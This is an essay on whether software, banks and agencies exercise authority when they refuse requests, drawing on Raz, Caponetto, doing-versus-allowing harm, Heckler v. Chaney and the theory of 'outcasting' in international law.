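# When a system declines to act: whether refusal is an exercise of authority, and what makes it legitimate

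## What it means for a system to refuse

Software now handles many requests that people used to put to a clerk, a bank manager or an officer, and it turns many of them down. A benefits terminal rejects a fingerprint, lending software declines an application, a language model (a program that produces text in reply to written requests) will not answer a question, and a weapon with a built-in check will not fire. Some people hold that such a refusal merely leaves the people refused as they were, while others hold that it can govern people as firmly as an order can. Which view is correct affects whether the refuser needs a right to refuse, because anyone who exercises authority over others needs a right to do so, while someone who stays out of their affairs usually does not.

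Suppose a woman goes to collect a monthly benefit she is entitled to, and the rules require her to prove her identity with a fingerprint scan. Years of manual work have worn down her fingertips, so the software scores her print too low to match the one on file, and the clerk sends her home without money. Everyone involved can truthfully say that they never chose to turn this woman away. The clerk followed the screen, the engineer who set the minimum score for a match had never heard of her, and the officials who made a match the condition of payment meant to keep out impostors, not people entitled to the benefit.

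*Computer says no* (Weggemans, 2025) recounts a public argument of this sort in Washington State, where prison software miscalculated sentences for thirteen years and more than 3,200 prisoners got out early. When a state senate committee asked the head of the corrections department why nobody had checked the calculations, he replied that he knew of no system that would catch a mistake in an algorithm. The chair rejected this answer: "this wasn't a computer mistake. This was a people mistake." The software let people out of prison, while the terminal denies someone access, but in both cases it is hard to find a decision and someone who made it.

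### Four things that look alike

From the claimant's side of the counter, a breakdown, an omission, deliberate refraining and a refusal all look the same. She leaves with nothing.

A system that has broken down is unable to act. Nelkin and Rickless's *Omissions*, a review of a book by the philosopher Randolph Clarke, reports his example of a man who means to go to the shop but forgets, and whose car battery was dead all along. On Clarke's view, the man failed to go but did not omit to go, because he could not have gone. A terminal with a dead sensor is in the same position, but the department that left the sensor unrepaired for a month is not, because it could have repaired it.

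In the broad sense, an omission is not doing something one could have done, whether or not on purpose. Clarke uses a narrower sense, in which some norm, standard or ideal must call for the act. This excludes the countless things nobody expected anyone to do. Clarke's later essay *Negative Agency* gives five conditions that together suffice for an unwitting omission, such as a clerk's overlooking a form at the bottom of a pile. The person ought to do the thing at a certain time, has the ability and opportunity, believes she can do it, does not do it, and is not aware that she is not doing it.

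Refraining from an act takes more than not doing it. According to Clarke, a person refrains if she can do the thing and believes she can, she intends not to do it, this intention prevents the act while leaving her free to change her mind, and she is aware of not doing it. These conditions are sufficient but not strictly necessary, since someone can skip a conference on purpose without thinking about it that day.

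Philosophers dispute whether refraining is itself an act. Michael Smith has argued that someone who decides against a chocolate refrains by keeping her arm away from the box, so her refraining is a bodily movement in a broad sense. Clarke replies that her arm may simply hang there under gravity, without her willing it. He grants that some refraining is an act, as when a mime works hard to stand motionless or a person who distrusts herself shoves her hands into her pockets. Logicians who study agency tend to define refraining as something an agent does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inaction versus Refraining/Forebearing* sets out a widely endorsed definition, RFp = BA(~BAp), which says that an agent refrains from p when she brings it about that she does not bring p about. Clarke and the logicians agree that refraining from something takes more than not doing it.

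This dispute matters less for responsibility than one might expect. Clarke imagines a doctor who is dining at a restaurant when she should be giving a life-saving injection. The death does not depend on the dining, since the patient would also have died had she gone dancing, yet we may still count it as a result of her omission. So even when it is true that someone did nothing, that may be no defence.

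Unlike the other three, a refusal needs a request, command or application to which it answers "no". Caponetto (2023), in *The pragmatic structure of refusal*, analyses refusing as a reply to a call that left the answer open. A request creates an obligation conditional on your saying yes, and saying no stops it from coming into force. Only some of these replies need authority. Anyone asked to take out the rubbish can turn the request down, but only the owner of a laptop, or someone the owner has authorised to reply, can refuse permission to borrow it. Caponetto reserves the term "proper refusal" for replies that need authority.

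A machine can refuse without having a mind. A working terminal connected to the payment system has the ability and opportunity to release the money or withhold it. The norm that calls for payment comes from the benefit rules, which the terminal need not understand. It can also answer a request, in the sense that it produces an output which clerk and claimant both treat as the reply. Caponetto writes about speakers, but her condition already lets an owner authorise another to answer, and a department does something similar when it installs a terminal. Refraining, however, requires belief, intention and awareness. A fingerprint matcher has none of these, so it cannot refrain. (Whether more elaborate systems have them is a separate dispute, which does not affect whether those systems can refuse.) If anyone refrained in the claimant's case, it was the officials, who intended that nobody without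 a match should receive money but had no intention about her in particular.

Even with human beings, observers easily mistake an intentional omission for passivity. Kärki warns of this in a dissertation on such omissions and concludes that one should hear the agents themselves. A terminal can provide a log at most, so the claimant has to ask the operator, the organisation that deployed the system and set its rules of use, whether she met a breakdown, an oversight or a rule.

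### What the refuser declines to do

Refusals also differ in their object, and an argument that works for one object often fails for another.

The fingerprint case and the declined loan are refusals to grant a benefit. The person who asks bears the consequence, and the natural questions are whether she had a claim to the benefit and whether the refuser had the right to decide who gets it.

Caponetto argues that someone who says "no" to a valid command is announcing disobedience rather than, strictly speaking, refusing. In her example, a general orders a private to fetch wood, and the private answers, "No, I won't do that." The command has already created a duty, and the private's answer doesn't remove it. If a friend started giving orders on a camping trip, the same answer would stop the order from taking effect, because the friend has no authority until the other person goes along with it.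 Ordinary speech calls both replies refusals, which does no harm as long as one remembers that saying "no" to a valid command doesn't cancel the duty to obey it.

Refusal can also mean declining to act against a third party. Nelkin and Rickless mention a police officer who could shoot a youth running from her but deliberately holds her arm down so that she will not. The youth gets away, and whoever wanted her to shoot is disappointed. The youth bears the consequence of the refusal without having asked for anything.

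The idea that refusal leaves people alone is persuasive when a police officer declines to act against a youth, but much less so when a claimant is refused and cannot pay her rent. Ownership can justify refusing someone the use of a laptop, and perhaps a bank's refusal to provide money. It cannot justify a private's refusal to follow an order, because he owns nothing in dispute and needs a reason strong enough to outweigh his duty. A single refusal can also affect two people differently. A language model that refuses to write threatening letters to a neighbour withholds a service from the user and protects the neighbour. The neighbour's safety is a good reason not to write the letters, but closing the user's account would need further justification.

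### Power, authority, legitimacy and enforcement

Power is the ability to affect what others can do or have, whether rightly or not. Someone who parks across a neighbour's driveway has power over whether the neighbour gets to work. *Automatic Authorities* (Lazar 2024) distinguishes three ways of exercising power: acting directly on people's interests, changing their options, and shaping their beliefs and desires. How much the power matters depends on how strong its effect is, how much of a person's life it affects, and how many people are subject to it. Refusals exercise power mostly by changing people's options. Lazar gives the example of a generative model that rejects a prompt for a picture of a celebrity and so removes that option for its users.

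Lazar also has a test for whether a system itself holds power, rather than the people behind it. The system must be able to affect someone substantially, must be able to do otherwise, and must not be under the effective control of another agent. It need not be conscious or a moral agent. A terminal that applies a fixed threshold fails the last requirement, so the power belongs to the department. Lazar thinks a system may pass if its behaviour comes from its own learning and it operates too fast and at too large a scale for its makers to control. He counts chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude as "pretty clear cases". They seem less clear than that, because the companies behind them have a fair amount of control. They write the terms of use, retrain the models and can withdraw them, even if they do not control each reply.

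Authority is a claimed right to settle what others must or may do, and whoever claims it expects them to treat the matter as settled. A teacher who sets homework expects her instruction to give the pupils a reason to do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) distinguishes several meanings of the word in political writing. One is merely being justified in issuing and enforcing directives. Another is the power to create duties, as when a government sets a speed limit of 55 miles an hour and so gives drivers a duty to keep to it. A full right to rule includes both, and the subjects also owe their obedience to the ruler. All of these differ from de facto authority, which exists wherever people generally obey because enough of them think the ruler has the right to rule.

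Legitimacy is being entitled to exercise power or authority, which is different from exercising it well. A referee who misjudges an offside is still the referee, and a spectator who saw it correctly may not award the free kick. Sociologists often use the word differently. For Max Weber, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) explains, a regime is legitimate when its members believe in it. A widely trusted terminal would be legitimate in that sense however often it failed, but the question about refusals concerns entitlement. According to John Rawls, legitimacy also requires less than justice, since institutions can be legitimate and still unjust. A benefits office may be entitled to ask for proof of identity and still choose a poor method of getting it.

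Enforcement means applying power to make people's conduct or situation match a rule. A parking fine does this after someone breaks the rule. A rule can also be built into equipment. Weggemans contrasts a speed sign, which a driver can ignore, with a speed bump, and treats a computerised gate that opens only for people in the system as the bump's digital equivalent. Lazar describes a leased car that stops working when the driver misses a payment. The disabled car only fails to start, but it is hard to deny that the lender is enforcing the lease.

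The gate also shows that power can work without authority, since it keeps visitors out whether they respect the rule or despise it. Weggemans holds that authority works through acceptance, so it is gone once compliance has to be forced. But the possibility of force may still help to explain why people defer to an authority.

### Raz on when authority binds

The most influential account of legitimate authority comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. In *The Problem of Authority*, he asks how subjecting one's will to another's could ever be justified. His answer has steps that the homework example can illustrate.

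1. A directive is a reason to act because of its source. The pupil has a reason to do exercise 12 because the teacher set it, and she would have had the same kind of reason to do exercise 14.
2. This reason takes the place of some of the pupil's own reasons; it does not join them on the scales. She is no longer supposed to weigh up which exercise would be most useful. Raz calls this pre-emption.
3. What can justify the teacher's authority is a set of reasons that applied to the pupil already, such as her need to learn algebra.
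4. The directive binds her if she is likely to comply better with those reasons by following the teacher than by working things out for herself. Raz calls this the normal justification of authority.

The replacement has limits. In the encyclopedia's example, a manager's instruction replaces an employee's judgment that another task would be more efficient. It might not replace the judgment that the task is dangerous or immoral, if those matters are outside the manager's authority.

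Raz reports that many readers found the account implausible, and perhaps too thin. Darwall (2011), in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, accepts that authoritative directives create pre-emptive reasons but objects that Raz's justification supplies "reasons of the wrong kind" for authority. A spendthrift might do much better by obeying his thrifty neighbour in everything, but the neighbour would still have no standing to give him orders. The objection also applies to machines, since an extremely accurate scanner could pass Raz's test and one could still ask what gave anybody the right to make this woman's income depend on it.

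On this account, the terminal's rejection can be authority over the clerk and bare power over the claimant. It does not direct the claimant to do anything, so she has nothing to obey. To the clerk, however, "no match" means "do not pay", and a clerk who has known the claimant for twenty years has to put that knowledge aside. Weggemans describes digital authority in these terms, as people acting on the world according to a technology. One could then apply Raz's test by checking whether clerks pay the entitled and turn away impostors more reliably when they follow the screen than when they look at faces and papers. In Washington, the staff deferred to the sentence calculator for years. Where it was wrong, they would have done better calculating by hand, as the governor had them do until it was repaired.

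### Three positions and three conditions

Scholars disagree about whether the claimant is also under someone's authority. One position is that a refuser exercises no authority over people, because it only withholds its help and does not tell anyone what to do. Another is that refusal can enforce a rule, because shutting people out of something they need can make them comply, as a punishment would. The legal scholars Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro call this way of enforcing law "outcasting". A third position is that refusal can preserve legitimate authority, because an official or a system that acts beyond its right forfeits authority it would have kept by declining.

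Whether a refusal takes something away or merely does not give it depends on the baseline for comparison. A claimant who is denied a month's benefits has lost nothing compared with a world that has no benefits office, but she has lost a month's income compared with what the law entitles her to.

Someone who thinks a refusal needs legitimacy can set three conditions for it. The grounds must be good enough (justification), the refuser must give reasons to those it owes them to (explanation), and the refusal must be limited in subject, reach, duration and use as leverage (boundedness). Lazar's standards for power overlap with these. He asks what power is for and how it is exercised, including whether it is used consistently and whether those affected can understand and contest a decision. But he also asks who exercises it, which the three conditions don't cover. He gives the example of contact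 tracing during the COVID-19 pandemic, when Google and Apple adopted a privacy-protecting design for their phones that could not support health officials' manual tracing. Lazar argues that even if the companies struck the right balance between privacy and public health, the decision should not have been theirs.

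## The case that refusing is not an exercise of authority

A stranger who refuses to give someone twenty dollars may disappoint her but does not exercise authority over her. People who think that refusing a request doesn't interfere with anyone would say the same of banks, public agencies and software. They have three arguments, which are easiest to see in the case of a bank that declines to lend a woman $2,000.

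A bank that declines an application issues no directive. On Raz's account, an authoritative directive replaces some of a person's own reasons for acting, but the bank's refusal replaces none of the applicant's. She can try another bank, ask her sister or do without, and her reasons for each are the same as before.

When the bank refuses her the $2,000, it also leaves her no poorer than she was before she asked, whereas a court that fines her $2,000 makes her poorer.

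And the bank is free not to help. In *On Doing and Allowing Harm*, an interview with 3:16 AM, the philosopher Fiona Woollard considers running a marathon to raise money for a life-saving charity. She would have a moral reason to run, and perhaps no strong reason not to, but nobody may blame her for not running or require her to justify it. If the bank has the same freedom, it needs no special right to say no. Caponetto's laptop owner does need authority to refuse permission to borrow the laptop, but that authority is over the laptop, not the borrower.

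A defender of this position can grant that refusals hurt, and even that some are mean. She claims that refusals need no legitimacy, because legitimacy is what people need to rule others.

### The prisoners and the drug regulator

Part of this view appears in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), a U.S. Supreme Court ruling about lethal injection. Prisoners sentenced to death in Oklahoma and Texas petitioned the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA had approved the injection drugs for the medical uses on their labels, but the prisoners said that nobody had tested the drugs for executions and that untrained staff would probably administer them. They feared a slow and painful death.

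They argued that using the drugs this way broke the federal law against misbranding. They also suggested that a drug with a new purpose counted as a new drug, so the FDA would have to find it "safe and effective" for executions. They wanted the agency to put warnings on the labels, write to manufacturers and prison administrators, seize the drugs from the prisons, and recommend prosecuting anyone who knowingly supplied or bought them for executions.

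The FDA's commissioner refused because he thought it unclear whether the agency had jurisdiction over executions, and he did not want to interfere with the states' criminal justice systems in any case. He wrote that the agency could decline even if its jurisdiction were clear, because it generally pursued unapproved uses only where it saw a serious danger to public health or a blatant scheme to defraud. An appeals court found this irrational, noting that the FDA had claimed jurisdiction over drugs used to euthanize animals, and said the agency should be ordered to do its job.

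All nine justices voted to reverse that ruling. Eight of them, in an opinion by Justice William Rehnquist, held that a court could not review the commissioner's decision, so they did not decide whether he was right. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, people harmed by a federal agency's action, or by its failure to act, can usually go to court. The Act makes an exception for decisions that the law commits to the agency's discretion. Rehnquist read the exception as covering statutes that give a court no meaningful standard for judging the agency, and he held that courts should presume it applies when an agency declines to enforce the law.

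He gave four reasons. First, an agency deciding whether to enforce has to weigh matters it knows better than judges do, such as whether it is likely to win and whether its money would do more good elsewhere. Second, an agency that declines to enforce "generally does not exercise its coercive power" over anyone's freedom or property, so it doesn't intrude on areas that courts often have to protect. Third, when an agency does act, judges have something definite to examine, since they can at least check whether it exceeded its powers. Fourth, declining to enforce resembles a prosecutor's decision not to indict, which has long belonged to the executive branch.

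Only the remark about coercive power supports the view that refusing is not an exercise of authority. The other reasons concern who should check the decision, and they fit poorly with that view, because an official who may choose which offenders to pursue, and whose choice judges must accept, has a good deal of authority. Rehnquist did not argue for the remark about coercive power at length, and he qualified it with "generally".

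### The exceptions, and Marshall's reply

Congress can rebut the presumption by writing guidelines into a statute. It had done so for union elections, where the Secretary of Labor had to investigate a member's complaint and sue if he found probable cause, so a court could review his refusal to sue. In a footnote, the majority left open whether courts could review two other kinds of refusal, but hinted that they might. In the first, an agency refuses solely because it believes it has no jurisdiction. In the second, it has "consciously and expressly adopted a general policy" so extreme that it abdicates its responsibilities.

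Justice William Brennan, who joined the majority, gave a longer list of exceptions in a separate opinion. As he read it, the ruling did not cover an agency that flatly denies having jurisdiction, repeatedly fails to enforce clear statutory language, refuses to enforce a valid regulation, violates constitutional rights by not acting, or holds back in return for a bribe. He accepted that courts should leave alone the individual, isolated decisions not to enforce that hundreds of agencies make every day.

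Automated refusals do not fit easily into that last group. An inspector who lets one case go makes an isolated decision, but a minimum score for a fingerprint match is a general policy that the software applies to everyone at the counter. Few such policies would be extreme enough to count as abdication. Still, Brennan's point that isolated decisions are too many and too mundane for courts to review is weaker when one setting produces thousands of refusals, because a court would only need to examine the setting.

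Justice Thurgood Marshall agreed that the prisoners should lose but rejected the presumption. He would have reviewed the refusal and upheld it, because the FDA had given an adequate reason, the prisoners offered no evidence of a different motive, and the matter affected only about 200 people. But he thought it "simply untenable" to separate coercive action from refusals to act. He wrote that agencies were created partly because a government's refusal to act could have "just as devastating an effect" on people's lives and freedom as coercion. He also warned that discretion can be "a veil for laziness, corruption, incompetency, lack of will".

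Marshall disputed the comparison with prosecutors too. A prosecutor who drops a case declines to punish a past act, and the whole public shares the interest at stake. People who ask an agency to act against an unsafe drug or nuclear plant usually want to prevent a future injury, often to themselves, and Congress may have passed the statute specifically to protect them. Marshall added that, according to legal historians, prosecutors acquired their discretion largely because private citizens could also bring prosecutions at the time. Private citizens mostly cannot enforce the drug laws. If the only body that can act refuses, the person who asked has nowhere else to go, whereas a rejected borrower can try another bank.

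The exceptions also gave him a reason to doubt the presumption. A court cannot tell a refusal caused by a bribe or a mistake about jurisdiction from one caused by a shortage of inspectors without asking why the agency refused. If courts must ask this every time, they are already reviewing the refusals they are supposed to leave alone.

Marshall's point about devastation shows that refusal can be a form of power, but not that a refuser exercises authority, which requires claiming a right to settle something. A millionaire who ignores a begging letter may leave its writer destitute, but he claims no right over her.

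### When a dismissal settles the matter

A better argument for calling some refusals authority comes from *Rochester Telephone Corp. v. United States* (1939), a U.S. Supreme Court case that Marshall quoted. For years the Court had tended to treat "negative orders", in which a commission declined to change anything, as beyond review. The doctrine went back to Procter & Gamble's complaint about railway charges on private rail cars left unloaded for more than 48 hours. The Interstate Commerce Commission dismissed the complaint, and in 1912 the Court held that judges could not review the dismissal.

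Justice Felix Frankfurter thought this capricious. If the railways had previously followed a different practice and the commission had ordered them to adopt these charges, Procter & Gamble could have gone to court, although the dispute and the ruling on it would have been the same. He wrote that dismissing a complaint on the merits and keeping things as they are is "an exercise of administrative function, no more and no less" than ordering a change. He allowed that ordering a practice might raise considerations that letting it continue does not, but he thought a court should take these into account in deciding the case rather than refuse to hear it because of them.

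A commission that dismisses a complaint on the merits has ruled on whose claim is valid, and it expects both sides to accept the ruling. It has exercised authority over the complainant even if it has not told her to do anything. The FDA's refusal is a less clear example, because its commissioner mainly declined to pursue the complaint and did not settle whether the drugs were unsafe for executions.

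Frankfurter's opinion also contains a counterexample to the argument that a refusal issues no directive. A statute barred railways from having an interest in competing shipping lines. The Lehigh Valley railroad asked the commission to rule that the ban did not apply to it, or else to give it more time. The commission refused both requests. It never ordered the railroad to stop running its boats, but Frankfurter observed that denying an exception to the ban had the same practical effect as a direct command. Refusals have this effect wherever people need permission to act. If an office refuses someone a driving licence, she must not drive. A bank's refusal of a loan does not have this effect, because no law forbids the applicant to borrow elsewhere.

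### Declining to act against someone else

*Heckler v. Chaney* does not apply directly to the woman at the benefits counter. The prisoners wanted the FDA to act against drug suppliers and prison officials, not to grant them a payment or a licence. The remark about coercive power has some plausibility there because the FDA's refusal spared those third parties from its coercive power, but an office that denies a benefit does not spare anyone in this way.

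The Administrative Procedure Act gives the denied applicant a stronger legal position. Bressman, in *Judicial Review of Agency Inaction* (2004), quotes its definition of agency action, which covers a licence or relief "or the equivalent or denial thereof" and lists failure to act separately. Frankfurter also distinguished between a commission's refusal to free a complainant from a restriction and its refusal to impose a restriction on somebody else.

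Even where an agency declines to act against others, legal scholars have found the line between action and inaction hard to draw. In *Reviewing Reviewability*, Goldberg (2016) compares the prisoners' case with one from 1967, in which drug companies obtained review of an FDA labelling regulation that the agency had not yet enforced. The Court used a broader notion of action for the companies than for the prisoners. She argues that the FDA's statement that it would not pursue the prisoners' complaint was also an action under the broader notion, and that the unenforced regulation might not have been one under the narrower notion. She adds that the distinction distracts judges from the harm people face, which for the prisoners was possibly a painful death. Goldberg would still modify the distinction rather than replace it, partly because judges could also manipulate a test based on practical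 effects.

Biber (2008) argues in *The Importance of Resource Allocation in Administrative Law* that courts have mostly reached the right results for the wrong reasons. In his view, they are weighing an agency's need to allocate its limited resources against their own duty to uphold Congress's commands. This would explain why the Supreme Court could decline to review the FDA's refusal to act in 1985, yet in 2007 allow highly deferential review of the Environmental Protection Agency's refusal to regulate greenhouse gases from cars.

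Biber's account gives a good reason for deferring to an agency that passes over one violation so that its staff can pursue another. It gives little reason to defer to a department whose terminal rejects an entitled claimant, because the department saves money only by not paying what it owes.

Bressman is less willing to give refusals special treatment. She argues that private interests can divert an agency from its public purposes by persuading it not to act, just as they can by persuading it to act. She would require agencies to explain decisions not to enforce the law and to follow published standards when making them.

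### Doing harm and allowing harm

In moral philosophy, the claim that a refuser leaves people alone becomes the claim that a refuser allows harm rather than doing it. Many philosophers hold that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it. If every refusal only allowed harm, refusing would be easier to justify than acting in a way that does harm.

A system that refuses to act might still have a great deal to justify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes a pair of cases by James Rachels. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath, while Jones, who planned to do the same, finds the boy already unconscious under the water and leaves him there. Most people struggle to see a moral difference. Warren Quinn explains this by saying that the distinction between doing and allowing harm affects how much it takes to justify the harm, so letting someone die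 without justification can be as bad as killing them without justification. On this view, a refusal that counts as an omission needs less justification than an act that causes the same harm, but it still needs some.

The distinction also differs from the one between action and inaction. In an example from the philosopher Philippa Foot, an actor spoils a performance by failing to turn up, although he does nothing. Jonathan Bennett gives the reverse case, in which a benefactor calls her attorney to cancel a direct debit and so allows a starving child to die. The fact that a terminal stayed idle, or that a bank's software sent out a letter, therefore does little to settle which side of the distinction a refusal falls on.

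Suppose the woman at the bank needs $2,000 for her rent by Friday. In one version, she asks for a loan of the bank's own money. In the other, she asks to withdraw $2,000 she has on deposit. In both cases the screen reads "declined" and her landlord starts eviction proceedings. Most people would say the bank failed to help her in the first case, but few would say that was all it did in the second. Some accounts of the distinction between doing and allowing harm cannot explain this difference.

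Foot classifies conduct by its relation to the sequence of events that leads to harm. Someone who starts the sequence, or keeps it going when it would have stopped, does harm. Someone who removes an obstacle to it, or fails to stop it, allows harm. The eviction is under way because the rent is due, and the bank fails to stop it whether it withholds a loan or a deposit, so both refusals seem to count as allowing harm. Foot also holds that rights against interference are generally stronger than rights to aid. That may distinguish the two customers' cases, but only if one can already say that withholding a deposit is interference.

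Bennett looks at all the ways an agent could have behaved. If most of them would have led to the harm, the agent's relation to it is negative, which roughly corresponds to allowing it. Most of what a bank could do on a given afternoon would not get this woman $2,000, so the bank again merely allows the harm in both cases.

Bennett's method gives odd results in other cases too. If Henry keeps still, dust will settle on an electric circuit and set off an explosion that kills Bill, while any movement at all would prevent it. The method counts Henry's stillness as positive, although most people would say that he merely lets Bill die. Bennett concluded that the distinction has no moral weight of its own, and that what matters is how easily the agent could have avoided the harm. But a bank can easily lend $2,000 as well, so ease alone doesn't explain why the depositor has the stronger complaint.

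Ownership explains the difference between doing harm and allowing it better than physical movement does. Woollard (2013), in *If This Is My Body*, imagines a boulder rolling towards Victor, who is trapped. A parked car would stop it, but Bob, who has a snakebite and needs to reach a hospital, drives the car away. Woollard says that Bob merely allows harm to Victor if the car is Bob's own, but does harm if it is Victor's, although Bob's movements are the same in both cases.

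Woollard agrees with Foot that particular sequences lead to particular harms, and she distinguishes the parts of a sequence from background conditions. The absence of a barrier is normally a background condition, but it becomes part of the sequence when the barrier belonged to the victim, because he has lost protection he had provided for himself. She applies this to money too. If the interest on someone's savings has been feeding a poor village for over a year and he takes the money away, he merely allows harm if the money is his, but does harm if it belongs to the villagers.

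Her justification is that a thing really belongs to someone only if that person's needs and wishes count for more than other people's in deciding its use. Owners therefore need protection against others damaging or taking what is theirs, and some freedom not to use it for others' benefit. This supports a liberty not to help, but only where helping would require using what belongs to the refuser. The bank may withhold its own money from the borrower, but it cannot rely on ownership to withhold the depositor's money from her.

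Philosophers disagree about such cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Samuel Rickless treats the removal of a barrier as allowing harm, and suspects that an agent's malice misleads people into calling it doing harm. Even if he is correct, the bank still has to explain what right it has to keep the depositor from her savings.

In many legal systems a deposit is a debt, so the bank owns the money in the vault and owes the customer the same amount. But the customer owns the right to be paid, which she got in exchange for her money. When the bank refuses to pay, she loses protection that she had provided for herself, which is what mattered in the case of Victor's car.

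Withholding the deposit can involve authority as well as harm. If the bank freezes the account for a fraud check, it claims a right to decide whether the depositor may use her savings this week, and it expects her to accept the decision. It may well have this right, perhaps because she agreed to such checks when she opened the account. But the bank needs that right to justify the freeze, and can't rely on the kind of freedom the charity runner has not to run.

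### Where the refused person was before

Whether a refusal leaves someone where she was depends on the baseline. If the baseline is the moment just before she asked, even a bank that withholds a depositor's savings leaves her no worse off, because she had no cash in her hand then either.

One could instead compare her situation to a world without the bank, but then the answer depends on when the bank disappears. If the bank had never existed, she would have kept her savings somewhere else, so withholding them costs her $2,000. If it had vanished this morning, her deposit might have vanished with it, in which case withholding it costs her nothing. The same problem arises in Shelly Kagan's example of a king who refuses food to his younger brother. The brother has squandered his inheritance, and he starves. If the king had never existed, the brother would have inherited the throne and lived,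 yet the king plainly lets him die rather than killing him.

Frances Kamm proposes a different baseline, namely what would happen if the agent did not intervene. This is clear enough when the agent could stop a rolling boulder, but with automated payments, the designers decide what happens when nobody intervenes. If a bank programs its system to pay every withdrawal unless a fraud check flags it, a refusal is an intervention. If the bank programs the system to pay nothing until a check succeeds, the same refusal is not an intervention. The customer's complaint should not depend on this choice, especially since the bank makes it.

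Wording can move the baseline too. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between plans against a disease expected to kill 600 people. When the certain option was described as saving 200 people, 72% preferred it to a gamble, but only 22% did when the same option was described as 400 people dying. Similarly, an office can call the same event "payment stopped" or "application not approved", and the second sounds much less like a loss.

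A steadier baseline is what the person was entitled to. By that measure, the bank takes something from the depositor but nothing from the borrower, unless it had already promised her the loan or the law obliges it to serve her. But this baseline is awkward for people who say that refusals need no legitimacy. They wanted to argue that nobody need ask about rights because the refuser did nothing to her. With this baseline, they have to settle who had a right to what before they can say whether the refuser did anything to her.

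Timothy Hall accepts something like this. He treats "denials of resources" as a category separate from standard doing and standard allowing, because their moral status depends largely on who has a right to the resource. He also thinks the rules for them do not rest on rights that people have independently of politics. This fits public benefits well, since the law that creates a monthly payment also determines whose it is. The claimant with the worn fingertips is therefore closer to the depositor than to the borrower. Her department might reply that the rules entitle only people whose prints match, but its officials required a match to find out who was entitled, and it would be strange if that check had changed who was entitled.

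An office that awards discretionary grants is more like the lender, because no applicant has a right to the money beforehand. But the money does not belong to the office's officials, so they cannot defend a refusal by saying it was theirs to keep.

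## The case that refusing can be a way of enforcing

Under the postal treaties of the mid-twentieth century, if a country blocked foreign mail from crossing its territory, other countries could stop handling its letters after giving notice by telegraph. They did this to make the country keep the rule, so their refusal was a form of enforcement even though they seized nothing and arrested nobody.

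In *Outcasting*, Hathaway and Shapiro (2011) count refusals of this sort as law enforcement. They define outcasting as "denying the disobedient the benefits of social cooperation and membership". Most of their examples concern states, but if they are right, a bank or a software company that only said no may still have exercised authority.

### Law without police

Hathaway and Shapiro were answering people who deny that international law is law. The American lawyer John Bolton, for example, argued that treaties are not legally binding because no international body enforces them the way American courts enforce contracts. Hathaway and Shapiro say such arguments assume that rules must be enforced to be law, and that enforcement requires a legal system's own officials to use or threaten physical force. They doubt the first assumption but accept it for the sake of argument, and they dispute the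 second.

Hathaway and Shapiro begin their analysis of enforcement with a driver who does not pay a parking meter. One rule required her to pay the meter, and another now requires her to pay a fine. If she ignores the fine as well, further rules may require the police to seize her car or her employer to hold back part of her wages. They call these further rules "secondary enforcement rules". Such rules may require or permit other people to harm the rule-breaker or to withhold something that would benefit her, as the employer does by holding back wages to enforce the parking rules.

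This could look like winning the argument by definition, so they offer two medieval legal systems as real examples.

From 930 until it submitted to Norway in 1262–64, Iceland had courts and a national assembly that made laws, but no police, public prosecutors or prisons. Victims had to bring their own cases. A court could fine the loser three marks for a petty offence or outlaw him for a serious one. A lesser outlaw had to leave the country for three years, and a full outlaw for life. A man who did not pay his fine became a lesser outlaw, and a lesser outlaw who stayed in Iceland became a full one. Anyone who sheltered an outlaw risked outlawry himself. Few people could survive in Iceland without their neighbours' help, so the threat of outlawry gave them a strong reason to obey the courts.

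They had another reason too. Anyone could kill a full outlaw with impunity, and the man who had won the case against him was obliged to. Hathaway and Shapiro acknowledge this but point out that killing is dangerous and that most Icelanders were not eager to try. Even so, Iceland is better evidence that law can work without police than that it can work without violence.

The medieval courts of the Catholic Church come closer to enforcing law by refusal alone. Church law forbade them to impose the death penalty, and bishops who threatened force could not carry it out if the offender resisted. They could excommunicate him instead. In minor excommunication, priests refused him the sacraments. In major excommunication, his neighbours also had to stop talking, eating and doing business with him. Kings sometimes supplied the force that bishops lacked. In England, once someone had been excommunicated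 for forty days, a bishop could ask the royal Chancery to have him imprisoned. Louis IX of France declined to act on such referrals, so bishops there had less force available to them. It is unclear how well exclusion worked. The courts used it so freely that one French provincial estate complained that most of the population was excommunicated.

Hathaway and Shapiro argue that medieval societies managed without police partly by choice, not only because they could not afford them. They say that Icelanders were proud of having no king, and that the Church thought physical punishment would taint its mission. They add that modern governments also enforce rules by withholding things. Congress can cut the budget of an agency that ignores its instructions, and states that fail to enforce federal law can lose federal money.

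The World Trade Organization (WTO) is their main modern example. If a member breaks the trade rules and ignores a ruling against it, the WTO lets the member that complained withdraw trade benefits up to an approved amount, for instance by raising tariffs, rather than punishing the offender directly. Raising a tariff is an action, so outcasting can involve more than declining to act. It counts as outcasting because the offender loses a benefit that members normally owe one another.

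These cases support the claim that outsiders can enforce a legal system's rules by denying benefits, but they don't show that every such denial is enforcement.

### How outcasting varies

Hathaway and Shapiro classify outcasting by five features, and international law has examples on both sides of each.

| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Must others take part? | In 1992 the UN Security Council required all states to impose sanctions on Libya over two airliner bombings. | A state that wins a WTO case may retaliate but does not have to. |
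| Must an authoritative body first find a breach? | A WTO member must wait for a ruling. | In 1978 the United States made French airlines file their flight schedules before any arbitrator had ruled on the dispute between the two countries. |
| Does the offender lose the same kind of benefit that it denied to others? | A country that blocks mail may lose its mail service. | A country that tortures its citizens may lose its membership of the Council of Europe. |
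| Must the loss be in proportion to the harm? | The WTO caps retaliation. | The Security Council need not match its sanctions to the harm. |
| May states join in if the offender did not injure them? | Any member of the postal union may stop the mail. | Only the state that complained to the WTO may retaliate. |

Refusing to trade also hurts the refuser, so states may not join in unless they have to. Hathaway and Shapiro think Libya would have felt little pressure if only Britain, Chad and Niger had imposed sanctions. Libya eventually surrendered the suspects, but this is one of dozens of cases in which the Security Council has used sanctions.

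In other cases, refusing is too tempting. A government may be glad of an excuse to keep out foreign goods, so the WTO requires a ruling before a member can retaliate and limits the retaliation. Human rights treaties have a different problem, since a state can't respond to torture elsewhere by torturing its own citizens. The Council of Europe instead threatens violators with the loss of other benefits of membership.

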